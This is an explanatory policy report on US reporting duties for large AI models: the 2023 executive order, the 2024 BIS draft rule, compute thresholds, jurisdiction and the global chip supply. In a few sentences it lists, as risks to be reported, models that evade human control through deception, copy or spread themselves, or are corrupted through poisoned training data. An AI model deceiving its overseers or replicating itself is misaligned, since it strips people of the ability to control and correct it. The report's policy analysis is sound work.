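# Reporting requirements for dual-use foundation models: compute thresholds and the reach of US jurisdiction

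## Foundation models, training compute and jurisdiction

Reporting requirements for AI models legally require developers to tell a government what they are building, how they have tested it and how they protect it. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to impose such requirements on developers of the largest models, which the order called "dual-use foundation models", and on owners of the computing clusters that could train them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. Parts of the design have since appeared in state laws and federal bills.

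Biden's officials assumed that the amount of compute used to train a model shows who should report. They also assumed that US law could reach most of the companies that mattered, because those companies were in the United States. To judge these assumptions, it helps to know roughly how developers make a large model and what gives a government jurisdiction over a company with customers all over the world.

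### How developers train a model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use for many tasks, such as writing code or summarising a contract. The term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call the most capable foundation models of the day "frontier models" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. US state laws and federal bills define a frontier model more exactly, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

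A foundation model is a very large network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, often a stretch of text with the next word held back, and the network produces a guess. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights a little to make the next guess slightly better. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answer, so no person has to label it. A large model goes through billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, so governments worry about the theft of weights, and a developer cannot take back an open-weight model, one whose weights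 anyone can download.

Each guess and adjustment is arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The 2023 order measures this arithmetic in operations. An operation is a single calculation on whole numbers or on floating-point numbers (a computer's form of scientific notation). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, often given in FLOP, for floating-point operations. People often confuse this total with the capacity of a computing cluster, which is a rate, measured in operations per second.

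Training a leading model on a few machines would take far too long. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. One H100 would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold for reporting. A hundred thousand of them would need about twelve days at full speed, but closer to a month in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. A computing cluster connects many chips through a fast network, which shortens these waits and lets the chips train one model together. Pre-training, the main stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training,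 which refines the model for use, takes less computing and more human labour.

A developer could use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a company which started later could overtake. The length of leading runs has grown only about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, while training compute has grown fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so most of the growth has come from more and better chips. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in theory perform 10^26 operations in under a day. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Compute appeals to regulators in large part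 because a building of that size is far harder to keep secret than a training method.

### What made a model "dual-use"

Section 3(k) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model as one "trained on broad data", which excludes a system trained only on chest X-rays, for example. The definition also said that such a model "generally uses self-supervision", contains "at least tens of billions of parameters" (in practice the weights, so this set a minimum size), and is "applicable across a wide range of contexts". Almost any large chatbot fits this description, but the last clause narrowed it to models that show high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or that could easily be modified to do so.

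One of the order's examples was a model that could enable powerful offensive cyber operations "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Such a model could search a widely used program for an unknown flaw, write code to exploit it, and attack many other targets the same way with little human effort. The order's other examples were models that help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control through deception.

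A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous requests, presumably because users can often get round them and anyone who holds the weights can train them away. Companies also had to report training that they only planned, and nobody can test a model's hacking skill before the model exists. The order therefore used training compute as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

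The phrase "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. Biden's order used the phrase more loosely, in a definition that doesn't mention armed forces and covers dangerous use by anyone. The label still fits, because the same skill is often both useful and dangerous. Finding a security flaw, for example, is the first step in either repairing or exploiting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys of defence-related industry, returned to the military sense when it drafted a rule to carry out the order. Because the bureau's legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers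 over industry for national defence, the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) explains at some length what AI models do for aircraft, tanks and missile launchers.

### Reports, publication, tests and licences

A government concerned about such models can require a report to officials, public disclosure, a test before release, or a licence. These requirements have very different consequences for the company.

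A company's report might be read only by the agency that receives it. BIS proposed that companies notify it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days, and it promised to keep the answers confidential. Publication lets outside researchers, customers and rivals check a company's claims, but companies will probably be less candid in public than with officials bound to secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish more about their systems, and they treat third-party assessment and the reporting of harmful incidents as separate tools with separate purposes.

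In a test before release, examiners get the model itself instead of a description of it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a voluntary version, in which the government has 30 days to examine a new system before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service points out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order also does not require a licence, which would stop a company from going ahead until the government agrees. Export controls, for instance, require a company to get a licence before it sends a controlled item abroad.

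Only a licence requirement stops a model by default. The reporting provisions of the 2023 order set no standard that a model had to meet. If a company had found that its model gave real help with making a nerve agent, and had reported this in full, it would have complied with those provisions and could have released the model the next day without breaching them. Officials who wanted to prevent the release would have needed some other power or the company's voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions that the Trump administration has since required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A duty to report does not include an order of that kind, but it does give officials information. Under the BIS proposal, they would have had some of it up to six months before a planned training run, which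 is valuable if somebody has the authority and the will to act on it.

### Whose law applies to an AI company

Lawyers distinguish between a state's authority to make law for someone, its courts' authority to apply that law, and its authority to compel obedience. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) explains that different rules govern each. The Restatement is a summary of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners. Courts consult it, but it is not law.

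The usual grounds for making law are territory, effects and nationality. A state may regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders. It may also regulate conduct elsewhere that has "a substantial effect within its territory", in the words of the fourth Restatement, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. Under section 402 of the older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, inside and outside its territory. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) also lists grounds for regulating conduct that harms a country's citizens or its vital interests, and crimes of universal concern, but these are less relevant to routine reporting.

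Anthropic is a useful example because its legal home, chips and customers are in different places. It is a Delaware corporation with headquarters in San Francisco. One of its main computing sites is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where it uses chips owned by Amazon. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates from satellite images, regulatory filings and other reporting that the site has the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, the type at New Carlisle, to train and serve Claude, so it is reasonable to say that the company trains in Indiana, though surely not only there. Once trained, Claude may process a request in any available geography unless the customer chooses otherwise (Anthropic, *Data residency*). Most usage is also abroad, although the United States has the largest share of any country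 in Anthropic's figures, at 21.6%.

The US government can base jurisdiction on nationality, because Anthropic is a US company, and on territory, because the chips are in Indiana. Each ground applies independently. Anthropic would still be a US national if it moved all its training to Norway, and training at the Indiana site would still happen on US soil if a French company rented it. If a French company trained in France and its only US connection was American users, the US government could rely only on the effects within the United States.

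Other governments also have jurisdictional claims over Anthropic. A country that hosts servers running Claude has a territorial claim over them, and a country with users can base a claim on effects at home or sales in its market. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are established, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. California's AI laws also depend on where users are rather than where a company is registered, according to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

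BIS chose a more secure basis for jurisdiction in its proposed rule, which would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law (including their foreign branches) and individuals in the United States. The rule would apparently have covered an American owner of the cluster, but not the hypothetical French company renting the Indiana site.

Even when the United States has a ground for jurisdiction, its courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. Ryngaert thinks some territorial links may be too weak to justify jurisdiction, and doubts whether clearing a foreign payment in dollars through a US bank account is enough. A foreign developer that used American servers for a small part of its work would raise a similar doubt.

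Forcing a developer to comply is harder still. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study of data centres outside the United States, that several governments may claim authority over the same facility because of its location, its operator's home country or its users. A government's actual control depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The United States would have little difficulty enforcing its rules against Anthropic, because the company, its managers and many of its chips are within reach of US courts. It could also assert jurisdiction over a developer in Hangzhou with no American staff or assets, on the basis of effects in the United States, but would have great difficulty making that developer comply.

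### From the 2023 order to 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified, and that September it proposed a rule for regular reporting. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule went no further. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for developers of frontier models. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary review of new models before release.

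## Why it matters that most leading developers are in one country

A rule limited to Americans and people in the United States, like the one BIS drafted, would be of little use if the strongest models came from somewhere else, so the case for it depends on where developers are. The argument has four steps:

1. Few organisations can train the most capable models.
2. Most of those organisations are US companies.
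3. A government can compel companies within its territory.
4. One national law can therefore cover most of the risk, without a treaty.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the first full account of the case for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect, measure and withhold it, and because very few companies make the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concluded that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

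The number of capable organisations stays small only while the best models need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield accepts that the case weakens if extra compute stops producing better models, if better algorithms make training much cheaper, or if developers learn to spread one training run over many sites.

The companies also have to count as American under a US statute, and whether they do is not always clear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Alphabet, a US company, owns it, and Epoch AI lists it under both the US and the UK.

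A government can compel a company only if a statute authorises the demand and the company has something to lose by refusing. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a company is headquartered and where it produces. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain but Switzerland hosts only one, whereas Vietnamese companies hold one and Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither link gives a government control by itself. The United States is unusual in having both the headquarters and the production of most leading developers.

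Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't quite follow. A law that applies to most developers covers most of the risk only if the most capable models are also the most dangerous, and if developers outside US reach stay far enough behind for a warning to be useful. A single uncovered developer that gave away a model able to design a nerve agent could do great harm, even if every other developer reported honestly.

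### Where the developers and their chips are

Every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, as measured by Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their closest rivals, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, are Chinese, and France has Mistral. The American lead is much smaller across the whole field, with 50 models to China's 30, according to Caixin Global's (2026) digest of Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

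Computing capacity is even more lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the US share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

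Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reported the same shares. These figures cover known clusters, while the newer figures cover chip shipments, so China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% may not be real.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the gap in computing capacity between the largest Chinese and American sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling units roughly indicates how much power the chips can draw. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips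 probably filled the racks, and arrived at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 puts the share between about 3% and 12%. If Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the central estimate is nearer 5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, James (2026) describes a report of a much bigger one, which Z.ai has equipped only with Chinese chips and partly switched on. The report is hard to reconcile with the known chip supply. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a full gigawatt would require well over half a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only about 907,000 in total by the end of March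 2026. The site probably holds far fewer chips than its power supply could support.

Still, a Chinese developer can cross the threshold of 10^26 operations. A site the size of Horinger could perform that many in about two weeks at full speed, or five to six weeks in practice. The shortage of chips has more effect on who reaches the next generation of models first than on who can cross the threshold.

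The claim that few organisations can train such models also needs some care. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together they come to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the two figures are comparable, nearly two-thirds of the world's AI compute was used for other things, such as recommending videos or serving other cloud customers. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute is outside the top labs. The remaining 11 million H100s could in principle carry out about a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time, each lasting a month. Many organisations could therefore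 cross the order's threshold if they could rent enough of those chips, but very few could stay in the lead, because the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which are all American companies. A regulator that required reports from both developers and the owners of large clusters could therefore check a developer's report against its cloud provider's.

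### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap may have narrowed since. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though the comparison isn't specific to China.

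Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US models depend a good deal on the method. Suppose a US model scores 140 in January, another scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if measured from the January model, which it has overtaken, and three months behind if measured from the July model, which it has yet to match. A straight line between the two US scores gives six months. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to each country's models, which is probably the least bad option.

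General scores can also hide large differences in dangerous skills. According to Caixin Global's digest of the AI Index, the best US and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a known software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. For a law concerned with cyberattacks, this gap is stronger evidence for the concentration argument than the 2.7% gap is against it.

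A seven-month lead gives officials and software companies time to fix some of the flaws a new model can find. It is far too short to negotiate a treaty, which is one reason a domestic law looked attractive.

### The chip supply chain

Because AI developers need chips, the US government also has some leverage over those it cannot order to report. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the nuclear-related dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59.

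Belfield proposes using this position to make companies accept oversight. Governments would let a developer accumulate the newest chips only if it submitted to regulation, and an international agreement would later extend the condition to whole countries. The condition could apply to any developer that wanted the chips, wherever it was based. However, the US government would need help from Taiwan and other places where essential suppliers are based, such as the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML.

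Huawei has become a serious chipmaker since Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, but it still produces far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Memory is the main bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also has a growing advantage in how much computing it gets from each gigabyte, so Huawei could catch up on memory and still fall further behind in compute.

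Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The US government might also give away some of its leverage through chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that US policy will fall somewhere between bargaining with China over export controls and enforcing them firmly.

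China can retaliate as well. It has some 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy come from there, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

Controlling chips also does little to stop finished models from spreading. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform.

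### Could developers move?

A US company could try to escape the quarterly reporting duty by leaving the country, but few would go to the trouble. Moving its chips abroad wouldn't be enough, because the BIS draft covered the foreign branches of US companies. The company would have to re-establish itself under another country's law and find computing capacity that no American company controlled, which is scarce. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Building a new site would also take time. The buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from a bare shell to nearly full operation.

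The objection is stronger for companies that don't exist yet. Founders can incorporate wherever they like, and a few dozen researchers can move to London or Abu Dhabi much more easily than a gigawatt of chips can. An existing developer might also train its models through a separately incorporated foreign subsidiary, which the BIS draft seems not to cover. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, so the subsidiary would have somewhere to train them.

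The best response to developers moving abroad is to make cloud companies report too. Belfield describes a requirement for US companies to tell the government about large foreign computing jobs in their data centres. Officials could then still see a developer that had moved away, for as long as it rented American hardware. A licence requirement, unlike a reporting requirement, might well drive a company out of the country, because a regulator could hold up its main product for a year.

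### Would a US-only duty help rivals?

Reporting is cheap. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Employing 50 people to write reports, at $400,000 each, would cost it $20 million, or 0.04% of that sum. The paperwork would hold American developers back much less than Chinese developers are held back by their shortage of chips and lower revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

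If a rival is four months behind, the 30 days of voluntary government review under Executive Order 14409 could use up a quarter of the lead. Reports on planned training runs need not delay anything, so this risk is an argument for keeping a reporting duty separate from a waiting period. It is also an argument against relying on voluntary review, because a company that agrees to wait may lose ground to an American competitor that refuses, while a mandatory rule would at least treat both companies alike.

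Espionage is a more awkward problem. An office that held every leading developer's training plans, test results and security arrangements would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The government could reduce the damage from a theft by asking for less detail, but it would learn less. Supporters of reporting can fairly answer that the companies are already targets. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could yet be expected to keep out cybercriminal gangs, let alone states.

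### One government, users everywhere

Nearly four-fifths of Claude's use is outside the United States, and OpenAI serves about a billion people worldwide. Most of these people cannot vote in American elections. The officials who read the reports would also be looking mainly for threats to the United States, so a model that was unusually good at attacking Kenya's mobile payment system might not get much attention in Washington.

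The best reply is that a reporting duty claims very little authority over other countries and would leave them free to make their own rules. Governments routinely inspect aircraft and medicines that their own companies make for export, and foreign customers are usually better off for it. Most other countries could not compel OpenAI to tell them anything, so without a US reporting duty, realistically no government would have the information.

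This convincingly defends Washington's right to ask. It is less helpful to Kenya, because BIS promised to keep companies' answers confidential and so can't easily share them. Belfield's long-term solution is an international agency, modelled on the one that monitors civilian nuclear programmes, to check and harmonise national rules, but Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades. Joint tests such as the British and American one of Kimi K3 are much easier to arrange, though they benefit only the governments that take part.

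### An unwilling or abusive government

If one government can oversee most of the leading developers, a change of president can undo most of that oversight. The current administration has chosen a voluntary system. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The best answer to this problem is for US states and foreign governments with large markets to impose their own duties, which a president cannot repeal by executive order. But this gives up some of the simplicity that made a single national law appealing.

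A government might also be too eager to have this power. Under the same order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after a classified test of their hacking ability. The NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it learned of a serious flaw in widely used software through a model, it could tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for its own use. The order provides for confidentiality and limits on use, but outsiders can hardly check a classified process. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that badly designed compute governance could harm privacy and centralise power.

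Supporters of reporting can reply that this danger comes from giving an intelligence agency the model itself. A report that a training run will start in March is much harder to abuse. Congress could also limit what officials may do with the reports and have a civilian agency collect them. That would reduce the risk, although a president who wanted to punish a particular company could still use a list of its weaknesses.

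### A worked example

Suppose eight developers can train highly capable models and five are under US law. Through a reporting requirement, the US government learns the plans, test results and security measures of those five, but nothing directly about the other three. If one of those three rents a large cluster from an American company, the government can learn of the cluster's existence and size from the owner's report, but perhaps not what the tenant is training.

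If two more developers appear abroad, how much this matters depends on what officials count. In the table below, the five US developers together use 6.1 million H100-equivalents, as the five leading labs did at the end of 2025, and each foreign developer uses 200,000. Each foreign developer has a 10% chance, independent of the others, of releasing within a year a model that gives serious help with an attack. The 200,000 and 10% figures are invented for illustration.

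| | Five of eight | Five of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Share of developers that report | 63% | 50% |
| Share of compute that reporting developers use | 91% | 86% |
| Chance of at least one dangerous release from outside | 27% | 41% |

The law still covers almost as much compute as before, but the chance of a dangerous release that nobody had to report has risen by half. Better reporting by the five US companies would not lower that chance.

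The reports might still help indirectly. If foreign developers are about seven months behind, the US companies' January reports are a reasonable forecast of what foreign models will be able to do in August. Officials could use those months to warn software companies or hospitals. The forecast works for the two newcomers only if they are also behind. If one of them is level with the leaders, officials would have to wait until they could obtain and test its model, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3.

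## What the 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule required

Reports from American companies can give officials early warning only if the companies have to send them. An executive order can't make companies report by itself, because it is an instruction from the president to officials. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require the reports under the Defense Production Act. The department first surveyed companies, then proposed a rule that would have required them to report without being asked.

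### What companies had to disclose

Biden and BIS wanted much the same information from developers. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), has the first three of these topics, and BIS added the fourth:

- current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and the physical and cyber security that protects the training process
- who owns the weights, who holds them, and how the company protects them
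- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous, and what the company did in response
- anything else about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

A spy could damage a model without stealing anything by slipping corrupted examples into the training data, which is one reason to ask about the security of training as well as of the weights. It also makes sense to ask both who owns the weights and who holds them, because a developer can own a model whose weights sit on a cloud company's servers, and a thief could take them from either company.

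The order required companies to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, was to write. Until NIST wrote that guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use software tools to influence real or virtual events (by moving money, for instance), copy or spread itself, or help people outside governments to get biological weapons.

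Neither text required a company to run such tests. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon would have had no result to report, although BIS could have asked why. The proposal also did not require companies to report an accident or a theft when it happened, so BIS might not have learned that a company's model weights had been stolen until it next sent the company questions.

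Owners of computing clusters had less to report. The order required any organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. BIS repeated this requirement in the explanatory part of its proposal but left it out of the regulation's list of questions, which covers only models. BIS could still have asked about clusters, because the regulation also allowed questions on other matters.

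### One company under the proposed rule

The rule that BIS proposed in the Federal Register in 2024 would have required a company to notify BIS if it was carrying out an "applicable activity" or planned to within six months. Applicable activities included training runs of more than 10^26 operations and the acquisition or development of a large cluster. Suppose the rule had been final in time for 2025, and that in March of that year Fernhill, an imaginary Delaware company, decided to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 September, on a rented cluster. Fernhill would have had to notify BIS of the planned run.

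Notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. In its April notice, Fernhill has to include everything it plans to do before 15 October, including the September run. The notice is only an email that identifies the activity. BIS replies with questions and instructions for answering them. The draft set no deadline for BIS's reply, but Fernhill has 30 calendar days to answer once the questions arrive. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, Fernhill has 14 days to send a fuller version, and another 14 each time something is still missing. If the answers are complete but unclear, Fernhill has seven days to explain them, though it can ask for longer.

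Fernhill reports the planned run again in July, along with anything new. Training ends in November, and the January notice covers the last quarter of the year. If Fernhill then has no further plans of that size, it still has to email BIS to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The last confirmation would be due on 15 October 2027, almost two years after the run ended.

A company that plans well ahead would give BIS three to six months' notice of a run, depending on where the start date fell in the quarter, but one that decides late could give none. If Fernhill decided on 20 April to start on 1 May, and trained for ten weeks, it would finish on 10 July, five days before its next notice was due. Even if BIS sent questions the day the notice arrived, Fernhill could wait until the middle of August to answer them. The draft did not require companies to correct a notice between quarterly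 dates, which was probably its biggest practical weakness as an early warning system.

Test results would also arrive late. The April questions come too early to cover them, because the model doesn't exist yet. If Fernhill tested the finished model in December, BIS asked about the tests after the January notice, and Fernhill took its full 30 days to answer, officials would read the results in late February or March, although Fernhill could have released the model at New Year.

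### Who would have had to report

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", meaning a US citizen or permanent resident, a US entity including its foreign branches, or any individual in the United States. The entity did not have to be a business. BIS noted that its definition of a company might include universities and research centres.

If Fernhill had a branch in Toronto, the branch would legally be part of Fernhill, and a large run there would count. If Fernhill instead set up a separate Canadian company, that company would be organised under Canadian law, and the definition does not mention foreign subsidiaries. Fernhill itself would then have to report only if it could be said to conduct the run, or if it acquired the cluster.

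A foreign developer with no American company and no staff in the United States fell outside the definition, wherever its customers were. The definition also covered individuals, with odd results. If a Chinese developer had an unincorporated office in Seattle, the definition would cover every engineer there but not the developer itself. It would also cover an American engineer working for Mistral in Paris. BIS did not explain whether an employee who works on a training run "conducts" it. It presumably didn't expect individual engineers to file quarterly notices about their employers, but the text could be read to require them.

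BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and expected the number to grow. The threshold for models was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so BIS was drafting for the next generation.

### Where the proposal departed from the order

BIS kept Biden's main threshold and changed several of the conditions around it.

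| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports on models | Companies, with no nationality test | Covered US persons |
| Main threshold for models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of the cluster's network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
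| Place of the cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
| Capacity of the cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

Network speed is the amount of data that can pass between machines each second, measured here in billions of bits (Gbit/s). Nvidia's standard systems moved from 200 Gbit/s links to 400 Gbit/s links with the H100, so a threshold of 300 Gbit/s roughly separates newer clusters from older ones. Dropping the single-data-centre requirement widened the rule's coverage, whereas the higher speed threshold narrowed it, because two fast-linked buildings on one campus could now count as one cluster. BIS gave no reason for either change, but both make sense if the aim was to find the sites where developers would train the next large models.

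The change for biology is harder to defend. Biological sequence data are the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins, and a model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus. Biden's order set the threshold for these models a thousand times lower than the general one, and the proposed rule dropped that lower threshold. A DNA model trained with 10^24 operations was at ten times the order's threshold but used a hundredth of the compute that would trigger a notice under the proposed rule. BIS promised to cover such models in a separate survey. Trump revoked the order four months later.

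BIS also widened the duty in places. The order covered dual-use foundation models, but the proposed rule would have required a notice for "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A company training a video generator of that size would have had to notify BIS and then, perhaps, explain that the model posed no serious risk. This breadth is reasonable, because it doesn't leave companies to judge in private whether their own models are dangerous. The catch-all topic of "other information" is more doubtful, because BIS listed it as a requirement of section 4.2 of the order, which has no such item.

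The order covered anyone who "possesses" a large cluster, but the draft regulation covered anyone acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one. A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect and planned no new one could have argued that it had nothing to report. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that companies that had already developed such clusters would have to report, so it would probably have corrected the wording in a final rule.

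### The Defense Production Act's information power

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and its operative titles are I, III and VII. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I allows the president to make companies accept and prioritize government contracts, and Title III allows the president to fund new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. BIS instead relied on the president's power to demand information under section 705, in Title VII.

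Section 705 is broadly worded. The president may obtain information, reports and records from "any person", inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. Congress specified that this includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base". A 2012 executive order delegated the power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to BIS. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, so the risk of prison for its managers might well be the stronger deterrent.

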